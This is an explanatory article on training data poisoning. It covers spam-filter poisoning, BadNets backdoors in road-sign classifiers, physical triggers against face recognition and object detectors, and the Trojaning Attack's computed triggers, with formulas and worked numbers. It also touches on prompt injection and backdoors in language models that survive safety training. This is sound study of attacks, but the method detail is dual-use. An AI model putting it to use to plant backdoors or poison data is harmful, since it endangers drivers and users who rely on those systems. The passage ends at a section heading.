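# Training data poisoning: how tampered images and hateful text change what a model does

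## What training data poisoning is and who can do it

Training data poisoning is the deliberate adding or altering of training examples so that a model trained on them behaves as an attacker wants. A machine-learning model learns its behaviour from examples rather than from rules written by a programmer, so a person who can change the examples can change the behaviour. Sometimes the change is a hidden reaction to one signal. For example, a road-sign classifier might identify stop signs correctly but mistake one for a speed limit sign when it carries a particular sticker. In other cases the change affects everything the model produces, as when a chatbot that learns from hostile users or polluted web text starts to write insults or falsehoods. Bad training data can cause such behaviour even without an attacker. The wider term contamination covers harmful, biased or false material in training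 data, whether or not anyone put it there on purpose.

### How a model learns, and what poison changes

A program that sorts photographs of road signs learns from pairs, each consisting of an image and a label that gives the right answer. The model is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, its parameters. During training the model guesses the labels, the training algorithm measures how wrong the guesses are, and it shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that makes them less wrong. It repeats this many times. The measure of wrongness on one example is the loss. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2019), in *BadNets*, the paper behind the stop-sign attack, write the objective as

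$$\Theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\Theta} \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(x_i),\, z_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $z_i$ its label, $F_{\Theta}(x_i)$ the prediction of a model with parameters $\Theta$, $\mathcal{L}$ the loss and $S$ the number of training examples. $\Theta^{*}$ is the set of parameters with the smallest total loss. For a deep network, training can be expected to find only a good approximation of this minimum.

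Pretraining, the first and largest training stage of a language model, uses the same objective on text collected mostly from the web. The input is a stretch of text, and the label is the next token (a word or piece of a word). No human labeller is involved, so whoever writes the text also writes the labels.

Poisoning leaves the formula as it is and changes the list of examples over which the sum runs. If an attacker adds $P$ examples $(\tilde{x}_j, \tilde{z}_j)$, the algorithm minimises

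$$\sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(x_i),\, z_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{P} \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\Theta}(\tilde{x}_j),\, \tilde{z}_j\big)$$

and nothing in the procedure marks the second group as foreign. (An attacker who alters existing examples replaces terms in the first sum instead.) To reach a low total, the model has to fit the attacker's examples along with the honest ones.

One might expect a hundred bad terms among ten thousand to make little difference. That would be true if every example had an equal bearing on every prediction, but it does not. The point is easiest to see in SpamBayes, a spam filter simple enough to work through on paper, which Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked in 2008. The filter gives each word $w$ a raw score between 0 (innocent) and 1 (typical of spam):

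$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{s(w)}{s(w) + h(w)}$$

Here $s(w)$ is the fraction of spam emails in the training set that contain the word, and $h(w)$ is the same fraction for legitimate emails. Suppose there are 5,000 of each kind, and a colleague's surname occurs in 20 legitimate emails and no spam. Its score is 0. Adding 101 spam emails that contain the surname raises its score to 0.83. If those emails also contain a common word that already occurs in half the emails of each kind, that word's score rises only from 0.50 to about 0.505. (SpamBayes then smooths these scores and combines the most informative ones, which does not affect the point.) The attacker's examples therefore have much more effect where clean examples are scarce. Backdoors exploit the extreme case, a signal that the clean data does not contain at all.

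Nelson and colleagues did this to tens of thousands of words at once by filling their attack emails with whole dictionaries. After they added 101 such emails to a training set of 10,000 messages, the filter put so much legitimate mail in the "spam" and "unsure" categories that they judged most users would gain nothing by keeping the filter.

### Four outcomes

Poisoning can aim at quite different results:

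- General loss of accuracy: a spam filter diverts so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off.
- One chosen input misclassified: a customer's filter catches a rival company's bid for a contract, while other mail arrives as usual.
- A backdoor, also called a trojan, which is a learned behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger (a pattern, object or phrase) is in the input: the stop sign becomes a speed limit only with the sticker on it.
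- A broad shift in tone or opinion: Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, turned offensive in less than a day of contact with users.

The contract example comes from Nelson and colleagues, who simulated it. They picked 20 legitimate emails as targets and sent 300 attack emails into an inbox of 5,000, each containing words that the attacker guessed would occur in the target. Guessing 30% of each target's words correctly was enough to change how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

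*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), provides a common vocabulary for such attacks. It classifies them by the property of the system that the attacker violates. An availability breakdown, such as a general loss of accuracy, makes the system useless to everybody. In an integrity violation, such as a single misclassified input or a backdoor, the system keeps running but gives the output the attacker wants. A privacy compromise leaks data or the model itself. For generative systems, the taxonomy adds misuse enablement, in which the attacker gets around restrictions that the owner has placed on the system.

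Vassilev and colleagues divide the poisoning of predictive systems, such as classifiers, into four types: availability, targeted, backdoor and model poisoning. The last is named for its method more than its result, since the attacker changes the model's parameters directly. A shift in tone does not fit this scheme well. An offensive chatbot still answers its users, so its availability is intact, and it needs neither a trigger nor a chosen input. Vassilev and colleagues call Tay the first example of a real-world poisoning attack, but they do not assign it to any of the four types.

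Other sources vary in how they use the term "poisoning". Vakanski (2023), in the university lecture *Poisoning Attacks*, treats the backdoor as the typical "adversarial" poisoning attack and separates it from "conventional" poisoning, which lowers accuracy. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, use "poisoning" for both, as NIST does.

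### Adversarial examples and prompt injection

Stickers on stop signs are also used in adversarial examples, which involve no tampering with training. An adversarial example is an input altered to fool a model that was trained normally. The attacker has to search for a pattern that happens to fool the network as it stands. A poisoner can pick almost any mark, including an inconspicuous one, and have the network learn to respond to it. Gu and colleagues draw this contrast with earlier sticker attacks on normally trained networks. But a backdoor requires more access, because someone must poison the training set and someone must later present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoors as the only attacks in the literature that require control over both the training data and the model's later input.

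Prompt injection also happens after training. The attacker puts instructions in text that a trained language model reads, either by typing them in or by planting them in a document or web page that the model will retrieve. This works because the model receives instructions and data through the same channel. In principle, one web page could be used for either prompt injection or poisoning. Its hidden instructions are a prompt injection if an assistant opens the page while answering a question, and they may become poison if a crawler collects the page for a training set. Taking the page down stops the injection but doesn't change a model that has already trained on the text.

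### Who can write to the training data

What an attack can achieve depends on what the attacker can see, what they can change and what they want. Together these make up the threat model. Vassilev and colleagues separate control over training data from control over labels, model parameters, source code and test inputs. They grade the attacker's knowledge from white-box (the attacker knows the whole system) to black-box (the attacker knows little or nothing beyond the ordinary interface).

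An outsourced trainer has the most power. In Gu and colleagues' scenario, a user who lacks the computers to train a network sends its design and the training data to a cloud service, which returns the trained parameters. The user does not fully trust the service, so they keep some labelled images secret and accept the network only if its accuracy on those images reaches a threshold. The trainer can do anything that meets this threshold, including adding examples, changing the learning algorithm's settings and setting parameters by hand. The test can detect a general loss of accuracy but not a backdoor, because the user's images do not contain the trigger.

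A distributor of model weights (the parameters, offered as a file) has similar power and needs no contract with the victim. Many developers download an existing model and fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller dataset. Vakanski describes an attacker who takes a popular model, inserts a backdoor and republishes it. The attacker does not control how the victim adapts the model, and a victim who replaces some of the network's layers may unknowingly weaken the backdoor. But fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors; Vassilev and colleagues cite research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning and additional safety training. Republishing a backdoored model is strictly model poisoning, though Gu and colleagues produced their backdoored networks mainly by poisoning the training set.

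Outsiders who publish on the web are far weaker attackers, but far more numerous. They usually cannot see the model or the rest of its data, and cannot be sure that a developer will collect their page or keep it. But developers need so much text that nobody reads it all before using it, which helps these attackers. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters may need 11 trillion tokens for efficient training. Outsiders often cannot control the labels either. Security companies, for instance, collect suspicious files from the public but let antivirus software label them. An attacker who cannot control labels needs clean-label poisoning, in which every tampered example still has a label that a human would call correct. This usually takes more examples than an attack with false labels.

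Users can poison a system that learns from its own use. Around the time of Tay, attackers sent millions of emails to try to retrain Gmail's spam filter so that later malicious mail would pass. On VirusTotal, a service that pools malware samples, someone submitted many near-copies of one ransomware family and caused the service to misclassify it. Vassilev and colleagues trace all three incidents to continuous updating, which let attackers see a released system and prepare examples for its next version. Language models are similarly vulnerable during post-training, the later stages that turn a pretrained model into an assistant, because developers take example answers and ratings from large numbers of people.

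Insiders, such as employees or contractors with write access to a dataset, could skip the filters that an outsider's text has to pass. There is little evidence about insider poisoning. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* warns that the damage to a business would grow quickly if an insider were involved, but it gives no example, and none of the three incidents above involved an insider.

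Besides these five attackers, Vakanski's list of entry points includes participants in collaborative training who send in poisoned updates, people who publish code that plants a backdoor when someone runs it, and intruders who alter a model after its release. The intruders need no training data, so their attack is not data poisoning.

### Early attacks

Data poisoning is older than deep learning. Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes a 2004 technical report in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd, at Dalhousie University, added common English words to the spam used for training and testing a filter, and found that the filter's precision fell. Vassilev and colleagues date the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when Perdisci and colleagues fed fake network traffic to Polygraph, a system that learned signatures for recognising computer worms. Other researchers showed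 that Autograph, a similar system, could learn signatures that matched harmless traffic, and so block it. The SpamBayes experiments followed in 2008. In 2012 Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, extended poisoning to a widely used type of classifier, which separates two classes by a boundary with the widest possible margin. They also turned the choice of poison into an optimisation problem. Their method copies a legitimate example, flips its label, retrains the classifier, calculates which small change to the copy would most increase the loss on a separate validation set, makes that change and repeats the process. The method assumes that the attacker knows the training data. Biggio and colleagues concede that this is generally unrealistic, but suggest that similar data could be used instead. Attacks using triggers followed in 2017 with BadNets,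 which Vassilev and colleagues count as the first backdoor poisoning attack.

### Three measures

Researchers who test backdoors usually report three percentages. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that is poisoned. Clean accuracy is the share of inputs without the trigger that the model gets right. Attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the model shows the target behaviour, meaning whatever the attacker wants it to do.

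Suppose an attacker adds a trigger to 100 of 10,000 training images and changes their labels to "speed limit", a poisoning rate of 1%. The poisoned model labels 947 of 1,000 ordinary test images correctly, a clean accuracy of 94.7%, where an unpoisoned model would get 950 right. The tester then puts the trigger on 500 other images, and the poisoned model labels 485 of them "speed limit", an attack success rate of 97%. None of the 500 shows a real speed-limit sign, because a correct answer on one would count as a success for the attacker. The tester can also run the unpoisoned model on the same 500 images. If it labels 5 of them "speed limit", ordinary mistakes alone would produce a rate of 1%.

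A backdoored model can be as accurate on clean data as a normally trained one. Vakanski reports that in the BadNets experiment on handwritten digits, the normally trained network had an average error of 0.5% on clean images and the backdoored network 0.48%, but the backdoored network misread more than 99% of images with the trigger. Some researchers count any wrong answer on a triggered input as a success, while others count only the attacker's chosen answer, so figures from different experiments are not always comparable.

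Poisoning rates also need care because they depend on the unit used. When dictionary emails made up 2% of the messages in the SpamBayes experiments, one version of the attack contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail, so the poisoning rate by tokens was roughly 86%. For large language models, the percentage may even be the wrong measure. ITPro quotes Anthropic, the AI company, on experiments in which success depended on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data.

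## Backdoored road-sign classifiers

Gu and colleagues presented the BadNets attack at a workshop in 2017 and published the full version in 2019. They asked whether a network can hold a backdoor without any change to its design. An attacker who could design the network freely could easily add a second network that detects the trigger and a final layer that changes the answer when the trigger is there. But in their scenario, the customer specifies the number and size of the layers and would notice an addition. The attacker can therefore change only the parameter values, and can use poisoned training data to find values that classify ordinary images correctly but change the answer when the trigger appears.

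### How the attack works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Pick a random share of the training images and copy them.
2. Stamp the trigger on each copy.
3. Give each copy the label that the attacker wants, and add the copies to the training set. The originals stay there with their correct labels.
4. Train the network on the enlarged set.
5. Test the network on ordinary images, then on images with the trigger.

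For an image $x$ with the correct label $z$, the poisoned copy is

$$\tilde{x} = (1 - m) \odot x + m \odot t, \qquad \tilde{z} = z_{\text{target}}$$

Here $t$ is the trigger pattern, and $m$ is the mask, a grid with one value per pixel, set to 1 where the trigger goes and 0 elsewhere. The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication, and $z_{\text{target}}$ is the attacker's label, which replaces $z$. If a pixel has a brightness of 0.3 and the pattern has 0.9 at that position, the pixel stays at 0.3 if the mask is 0 and becomes 0.9 if the mask is 1. A mask value of 0.5 would give 0.6, making the trigger half transparent. The formula is shorthand for a step that Gu and colleagues describe in words.

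The attacker in BadNets is the outsourced trainer described earlier, who can change the training procedure freely. Later papers sometimes describe this attacker as weaker. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (Wenger, Passanati and colleagues, 2020) cites BadNets among attacks in which the attacker can add mislabelled images to the training data but has no other control over training. But in some of their digit experiments, Gu and colleagues had to change the step size (how far each update moves the parameters) or the batch size (how many examples go into each update) before the training error settled. An outsider who only supplies images could not have made these changes, so BadNets alone is not evidence that an outsider would succeed.

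### Handwritten digits

The first experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Gu and colleagues tried two triggers, a single bright pixel in the bottom right corner and a small pattern of bright pixels in the same place. They checked beforehand that this corner was dark in every clean image.

In the single-target attack, the attacker tries to make the network classify one digit as another, for example a 1 as a 5. Gu and colleagues ran this attack for all 90 pairs of different digits, using the single-pixel trigger. The error on clean images ranged from 0.45% to 0.67%, compared with 0.5% for a network trained on untampered data. The least successful attack, from 1 to 5, worked on 99.91% of images with the trigger.

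In the all-to-all attack, the network should label a 0 as a 1, a 1 as a 2, and so on when the trigger, a bright pixel, is present. This requires more than giving one fixed answer, because the network must recognise the digit before it can give the next one. The network still learned to do it, with the success rate of more than 99% mentioned earlier.

When Gu and colleagues raised the poisoned share of the training set from 10% to 33% and then 50%, the error on triggered images fell and the error on clean images rose. The attack worked even at 10%, though that is far more of a dataset than most outsiders could contribute.

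They then examined the filters in the networks' first layer. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, and its output is high wherever the image matches the grid. Both the single-pixel network and the pattern network appeared to have filters dedicated to the trigger. Training had therefore built something like the trigger detector that the attacker was not allowed to add, using capacity already in the customer's design.

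### Why training builds a backdoor

A toy classifier is enough to explain this. Suppose it separates stop signs from speed-limit signs with a single score, the evidence for "speed limit" minus the evidence for "stop". If the score is positive, the answer is "speed limit". An octagonal shape contributes −4, and a sticker contributes $w$, a parameter that training can adjust:

$$\text{score} = -4 \cdot \text{octagon} + w \cdot \text{sticker}$$

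Each feature is 1 if present and 0 if absent. A clean stop sign has no sticker, so its score is −4 whatever the value of $w$. Clean images therefore do not constrain $w$.

A poisoned image contains an octagon and a sticker and carries the label "speed limit". Its score is $w - 4$. With the logistic loss, a common choice for two-way classification, the classifier's probability for "speed limit" is

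$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,4 - w}}$$

At $w = 0$ this probability is 1.8%, so the loss on the poisoned image is large and training raises $w$. At $w = 4$ the probability is 50%, and at $w = 8$ it is 98.2%. Training could also reduce the loss by weakening the −4 for the octagon, but that would cause errors on clean stop signs. Raising $w$ does not cause these errors, because $w$ affects only the attacker's sum in the poisoned training objective given earlier.

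By the same arithmetic, a classifier with $w = 0$ and one with $w = 8$ give each of the customer's clean test images exactly the same score, so the customer cannot detect the backdoor with clean images, however many they use.

It also explains why a common object makes a poor trigger. Suppose the training set has 100 poisoned images of stop signs with a sticker and 300 correctly labelled photographs of stop signs with the same sticker. If the octagon still contributes −4, training settles where $p$ equals the poisoned share of these images, 25%. Then $w$ is about 2.9, and the classifier still outputs "stop". In the digit experiment, no clean images contained the trigger, because their corner was always dark.

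The toy classifier does not explain the all-to-all attack. If the trigger only added a fixed bonus to each label's score, 1 would need a bigger bonus than 0, 2 a bigger one than 1, and so on up to 9, but 0 would also need a bigger bonus than 9, which is impossible. A deep network can learn the attack because its inner layers combine the trigger with the digit. Real networks also share features between tasks, so a backdoor may still lower accuracy on clean images somewhat, as it did with road signs.

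### American road signs

Gu and colleagues used Faster R-CNN to detect and classify road signs. The network proposes regions of a photograph that may contain a sign, then classifies each region. They trained it on 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop, speed limit and warning. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. They scaled each trigger to the size of the sign in the photograph but did not tilt it to match the sign's angle. In the single-target version of the attack, they labeled stop signs bearing a trigger as speed-limit signs.

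| Network | Clean accuracy, all signs | Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs labelled "speed limit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | – |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

Gu and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy on clean images as less than 1%. This is true of the yellow-square network, and the flower network improved slightly, but the bomb network lost 2.9 points. The loss on genuine speed-limit signs was larger than the average loss, at 12 points for the bomb network. A customer who checked each class separately and knew how accurate a network without a backdoor should be might have become suspicious.

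In a random-target version, each triggered sign carried a randomly chosen wrong label. With the yellow square as the trigger, the backdoored network was 86.4% accurate on clean signs and 1.3% on triggered ones. An unpoisoned network's accuracy also fell when the square was present, from 90.0% to 82.0%, so the square caused some mistakes by itself, though far fewer than the backdoor did.

Gu and colleagues tested the backdoor on a real stop sign near their office by sticking a yellow Post-it note on it and photographing it. The backdoored network labelled the sign a speed limit with 95% confidence, even though the squares in its training images had been added digitally. This test used only one photograph of one sign.

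The researchers found no first-layer filters dedicated to the trigger in the sign networks. They suggest this is partly because signs, and therefore triggers, appear at many sizes and angles in this dataset. They did find three groups of neurons in the last convolutional (filter-based) layer that were active only when the trigger was present. The rest behaved the same with or without it.

### Retraining for Swedish signs

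The third experiment tested transfer learning, the adaptation of an existing network to a new task. Gu and colleagues simulated a user who downloads the backdoored US network and adapts it to Swedish signs. The user keeps the convolutional layers, which turn the image into features, and replaces the layers that turn features into labels. The user then trains the new layers on clean Swedish signs in five categories.

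| Source of the Swedish network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| Honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored US network, strengthened by a factor of 20 | 68.3% | 45.1% |

The trigger lowered the honest network's accuracy by 2.5 points and the backdoored network's by 13.3 points. The better-known figure from BadNets, an average drop of 25%, comes from a strengthened version of the attack, in which Gu and colleagues multiplied the incoming weights and biases of the neurons that respond to the trigger. With a factor of 20, the backdoored network's accuracy was 25.1 points below the honest network's on triggered signs and 4.4 points below on clean signs. Multiplying the weights and biases edits the parameters directly, so it is model poisoning on top of data poisoning. An attacker who could only add images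 to a dataset should expect something closer to the 13-point drop.

The toy classifier suggests why the backdoor survived. The user kept the layers that contain the trigger neurons. Those neurons stay inactive on clean Swedish signs, so training leaves the new weights leading out of them close to their random starting values. When the trigger appears, the neurons activate and send what amounts to noise into the final layers. This would also explain why the trigger caused more mistakes in all five sign categories but didn't push the network toward one chosen label. The learned link between the trigger and the speed-limit label was partly in the layers that the user discarded.

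None of this matters unless somebody downloads the backdoored file, so Gu and colleagues looked at how easily an attacker could swap one in. The Caffe Model Zoo, a popular source of trained networks, listed 44 models at the time. Of 27 models with a description page on GitHub, 20 gave no checksum, a fingerprint of the file that lets a user detect a substitution. One popular model had a checksum that did not match its file, and none of the 25 comments on its page mentioned the mismatch. The software library Keras did list checksums, but a bug stopped its download function from checking them. (An attacker who has a finished network but not its training data can use a different method, the Trojaning Attack of 2018.)

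### Real objects as triggers

On a road, the attacker has to put an object in front of the car's camera because they cannot edit its images directly. The camera will record the object from various distances and angles and in changing light.

Wenger and colleagues tested everyday objects as triggers for face recognition. They took 3,205 photographs of ten volunteers, indoors and outdoors, with and without seven objects: coloured dot stickers, sunglasses, two temporary tattoos, white tape, a bandana and clip-on earrings. Their attacker could add mislabelled photographs but could not alter the training process, a weaker attacker that BadNets did not test. With 25% of the training data poisoned, six of the seven triggers succeeded on at least 98% of photographs in one network, and on between 81% and 100% in two others. The earrings succeeded on only 69% in the first network. Wenger and colleagues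 attribute this to the earrings' position, because the networks relied on the middle of the face and were less sensitive to its edges.

Networks trained on images with an object digitally pasted in also responded when a person wore the real object, which fits the Post-it result. In a smaller test on nine kinds of everyday object, with a smiley sticker as the trigger, poisoning 10% of the training data was enough for the attack to succeed more than 90% of the time. The backdoors also evaded four defences, including Neural Cleanse, which tries to reconstruct the trigger from the model.

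These results make a sticker on a road sign look plausible as a backdoor trigger, but the attacker had to supply between 15% and 25% of a small dataset. The face in each photograph was also large and near the camera, whereas a car's software has to detect a sign that may take up a tiny part of the scene.

### Cropped signs and whole scenes

A classifier returns one label for a picture already cropped to the sign. Cars need a detector, which must find each sign in the whole scene, draw a box around it and label the box.

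In *On the Credibility of Backdoor Attacks Against Object Detectors* (2024), Doan, Nguyen and colleagues tested this difference with videos taken from moving cars and drones. For the sign videos, a phone on the dashboard filmed roadside signs from 10 to 60 metres away as the car passed at 30 to 80 km/h. They concluded that the usual method, poisoning with digitally stamped images, works on classifiers but does not produce effective real-world attacks on detectors. They then built their own attack for detectors, Morphing, which they describe as remarkably successful. In demonstrations on their project page, the detector identifies real stop, give way and keep-left signs as 110 km/h limits when the signs carry the trigger.

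Dunnett, Arablouei and colleagues (2026), in *BadDet+*, found that the usual attack success rate counts some attacks as successful even though the detector still reports the true sign. A detector can return several boxes for one object, so after poisoning it may report both the correct speed limit and a false stop sign in the same place. They therefore also measured the share of triggered signs for which the detector still reports the true class. They trained four detectors on street photographs with a digital blue square as the trigger, then tested them on photographs of real signs with a physical trigger, from a dataset by Doan and colleagues. BadDet is an older attack that only poisons data, while BadDet+ also changes the training process. The following figures are averages over several fixed trigger positions.

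| Detector | BadDet: false sign reported | BadDet: true sign still reported | BadDet+: false sign reported | BadDet+: true sign still reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCOS | 79.8% | 81.2% | 85.2% | 44.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 94.1% | 99.0% | 89.8% | 26.8% |
| DINO | 79.8% | 22.2% | 81.5% | 18.5% |
| YOLOv5 | 82.1% | 21.8% | 67.7% | 30.9% |

On Faster R-CNN, the type of detector used in the BadNets sign experiment, poisoned data almost always added the false sign but almost never removed the true one. Even at the maximum poisoning rate, FCOS and Faster R-CNN still produced these double detections. To prevent them, BadDet+ adds a penalty to the loss whenever the detector remains confident in the true class of an object carrying the trigger. This requires control of training, so the attacker is again the outsourced trainer or a distributor of finished models.

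Dunnett and colleagues conclude that data poisoning alone is unreliable against detectors, but in their own tests on DINO and YOLOv5, the older attack usually replaced the true sign. On YOLOv5 it did better than BadDet+. These results are also hard to reconcile with the blunter conclusion of Doan and colleagues about digital stamping. The choice of measure may explain part of the disagreement, but the type of detector clearly matters too.

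Making a sign disappear was harder than changing its label. One data-only method hid about 0.5% of the photographed signs from Faster R-CNN and 70% from DINO, while BadDet+ hid 62% and 85%. Dunnett and colleagues also fine-tuned their backdoored detectors on 50 or 100 clean images, using the same task and the same kinds of sign, but in most cases this did not neutralise the backdoor.

### Distance, angle and light

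In *Detector Collapse* (2024), the success rate of triggers with a fixed pattern, measured over 100 video frames, fell significantly as the camera's distance and angle changed. The remedy was to train on many slightly different images of an everyday object, a basketball, and then use a real basketball as the trigger. As in the toy classifier, training raises the weight on whatever feature the poisoned images share. If they all show the same flat pattern from the front, that feature may be absent when the object is filmed from the side, which would explain the drop in success rate.

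In contrast, *Dangerous Cloaking* (2022) reports success rates at or close to 100% in most of its test videos and describes the attack as robust to factors such as distance and angle. But its triggers were natural objects near people, such as T-shirts, meant to make the person vanish from the detector's output. A T-shirt is a much larger target than a sticker on a distant sign. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Cloaking Backdoor Attacks on Object Detector in Real-World* (2025) extends this work with about 11,800 annotated frames, collected because no such dataset of natural triggers existed.

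*FIGhost* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives some of the most detailed measurements for road signs. Its trigger is a mark in fluorescent ink that is invisible until lit by an ultraviolet lamp, so the attacker can choose when to activate it. The attack had three goals, which were to hide a sign, to turn a blank board into a sign and to change one sign into another. The researchers photographed real signs, 60 cm across, from 5 metres away, with the surrounding light kept at about the level of an overcast day. Across 104 photographs with the trigger, the attack succeeded at least 94% of the time on two detectors and on two vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words. The detectors' performance on clean images hardly changed. As with BadDet+, the attacker controlled the whole training process.

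The attack succeeded much less often once the camera was more than 20 metres from the sign. Yuan and colleagues argue that this does not reduce the danger, since a car decides what to do only after it is close enough to recognise the sign. However, if a car's camera has already recognised the stop sign from further away, the car's response depends on whether its software uses the earlier reading or the later one. At 50 km/h, the car covers the last 20 metres in about a second and a half. Yuan and colleagues attribute the drop to the sign's small size in the image, though, and at that size the model may not recognise the sign correctly either.

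### The rest of the car

A wrong label from a sign detector does not necessarily make a car act wrongly. Yuan and colleagues, Dunnett and colleagues, and Gu and colleagues all ran their models on photographs, without a map, a second sensor or any control over a vehicle, so the effect of adding these can only be inferred.

If the camera reports a speed limit where the car's map records a stop sign, the attack fails as long as the software gives priority to the map or to the more cautious reading. Maps help less with temporary signs at roadworks or recently installed signs. Radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) cannot reliably read signs, but they can detect a vehicle crossing the junction, so they might prevent a collision even if the car fails to stop at the sign. The car also films a sign many times as it approaches, so if the trigger works in only some frames, the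 correct readings may override the false ones. If the detector reports both a stop sign and a speed limit, as Faster R-CNN did after data poisoning, the outcome depends on how the software resolves the conflict.

Other components offer less protection if an attacker can poison them too. In *Towards Stealthy and Effective Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection* (2025), a traffic cone activated a backdoor in a lane-detection model in four real driving scenes. *MOBA* (2025) presents a backdoor for lidar-based detectors that depends on how the trigger's material reflects the laser, and describes earlier physical attacks on lidar as unreliable across angles and distances. An attacker would need to poison several models and trigger all their backdoors at once to defeat a car that cross-checks its components. A supplier who trains the whole system could attempt this, but it is much harder for someone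 who contributes images to one dataset.

*CIS-BA* (2025) describes research on backdoors in detectors as still at an early stage, and *DETOUR* (2026) calls backdoor attacks on detectors less explored than those on classifiers. *Phantom* claims that its attack, which uses interactions between objects as triggers, works in physical settings.

All the road results above come from staged tests, and none documents a real traffic incident caused by a poisoned model. This is weak evidence that no incident has happened, because the researchers were building attacks and did not search accident records. Such an incident would also be hard to recognise. Once somebody has removed the sticker or switched off the lamp, the model reads the sign correctly, so an investigator who tests it on ordinary photographs will find nothing wrong.

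## Trojan triggers computed from a finished network

In BadNets, the attacker copies and relabels training images. But developers who publish a finished network usually keep its training data private, so someone who downloads the network has no images to copy. In *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (2018), Liu, Ma and colleagues devised an attack that works without the original data. The attacker, who can read and change every parameter, computes a trigger from the parameters, retrains part of the network to respond to it, and republishes the network.

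The main example is VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network that matches each photograph to one of 2,622 people. The attack is meant to leave ordinary recognition intact but make the network identify any face with a small stamp on it as one chosen person.

### Computing the trigger

Each neuron in a network outputs a number, called its activation, which later layers use as input. The attacker looks for an internal neuron that a small patch of pixels can push to a very high activation.

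The attacker first chooses a mask $m$, which fixes the trigger's shape and position as in the BadNets formula, and a layer to take the neuron from. Within that layer, the attacker picks the neuron with the strongest connections to the layer before it:

$$n = \arg\max_{t} \sum_{j} |W_{j,t}|$$

Here $W_{j,t}$ is the weight from neuron $j$ in the preceding layer to neuron $t$. Liu and colleagues added this rule because they found that the activation of weakly connected neurons hardly changed, however long they adjusted the pixels.

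The attacker then searches for pixel values that minimise the cost

$$C(x) = \sum_{k} \big(v_k - f_k(x)\big)^2$$

where $f_k(x)$ is the activation of the $k$-th chosen neuron on input $x$, and $v_k$ is a high value that the attacker sets as a target. With a single neuron, which worked best on faces, the sum has one term. The search starts with random pixels inside the mask and zeros outside it, and repeats the update

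$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\big(m \odot \nabla_x C(x)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x C(x)$ gives the effect of each pixel on the cost, $\eta$ is the step size, and the mask prevents any change outside the trigger. The search adjusts the input while keeping the network's parameters fixed, the reverse of ordinary training.

Suppose a neuron adds up two pixels with weights 3 and −2. If both pixels start at 0.5, its activation is 0.5. With a target of 10 and a step size of 0.005, one update moves the first pixel to 0.785 and the second to 0.31, which raises the activation to about 1.7. If pixels can only range from 0 to 1, the activation can never exceed 3, but updating toward the target still changes the pixels in a way that raises it. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, the target was 100 and the activation rose from 0.1 to 10, which was enough.

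The attack's success depended heavily on the choice of neuron. In one test on VGG-Face, the trigger computed for the best-connected neuron raised its activation from 0 to 107, and the attack succeeded on 91.6% of stamped photographs of people the network was trained to recognize. With a randomly chosen neuron, the activation stayed at 0 and the success rate was 47.4%.

The attack also depended on which layer the attacker chose, and the best was usually somewhere in the middle. Neurons near the input each respond to only a small part of the image, so most of the trigger has no effect on them. Choosing a layer near the output leaves the attacker few layers to retrain.

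### Reconstructing training inputs

The attacker also needs ordinary examples, so that retraining does not damage the network's normal behaviour. Liu and colleagues obtained them from the network itself. For each of the 2,622 people, they started with an image made by averaging many faces from an unrelated public dataset. They then adjusted all the image's pixels until the network's confidence that it showed that person rose from about 0.1 to nearly 1.

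The resulting image usually looks nothing like the person. It contains whatever features the network uses to identify that person, and Liu and colleagues claim that it works about as well for retraining as a real photograph.

These stand-in images tend to have many sharp differences between neighbouring pixels, which the retrained network might learn as if they were useful features. Liu and colleagues therefore smoothed each image as they adjusted it, while keeping it close to the unsmoothed version. With smoothing, the backdoored network in their example was 71.4% accurate on clean faces, compared with 69.7% without it.

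### Retraining part of the network

The attacker adds each stand-in to the new training set twice, once clean and labeled as the person it represents, and once with the trigger and labeled as the attacker's chosen person. The attacker then retrains only the layers between the selected neuron and the output, starting from the layers' existing parameters.

Retraining strengthens the connection from the selected neuron to the chosen person's output. In Liu and colleagues' illustration, the weight rises from 0.5 to 1. This adds only 0.05 to the chosen person's score when the neuron's activation is 0.1, as on an ordinary face, but adds 5 when the trigger raises the activation to 10. A modest change in one weight can therefore have a large effect on faces stamped with the trigger and almost none on others.

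Some ordinary faces may also activate the neuron, and the stronger connection would make the network mistake them for the chosen person. Including the clean stand-ins in retraining counteracts this by reducing other weights that feed into that person's output.

### Simpler designs that failed

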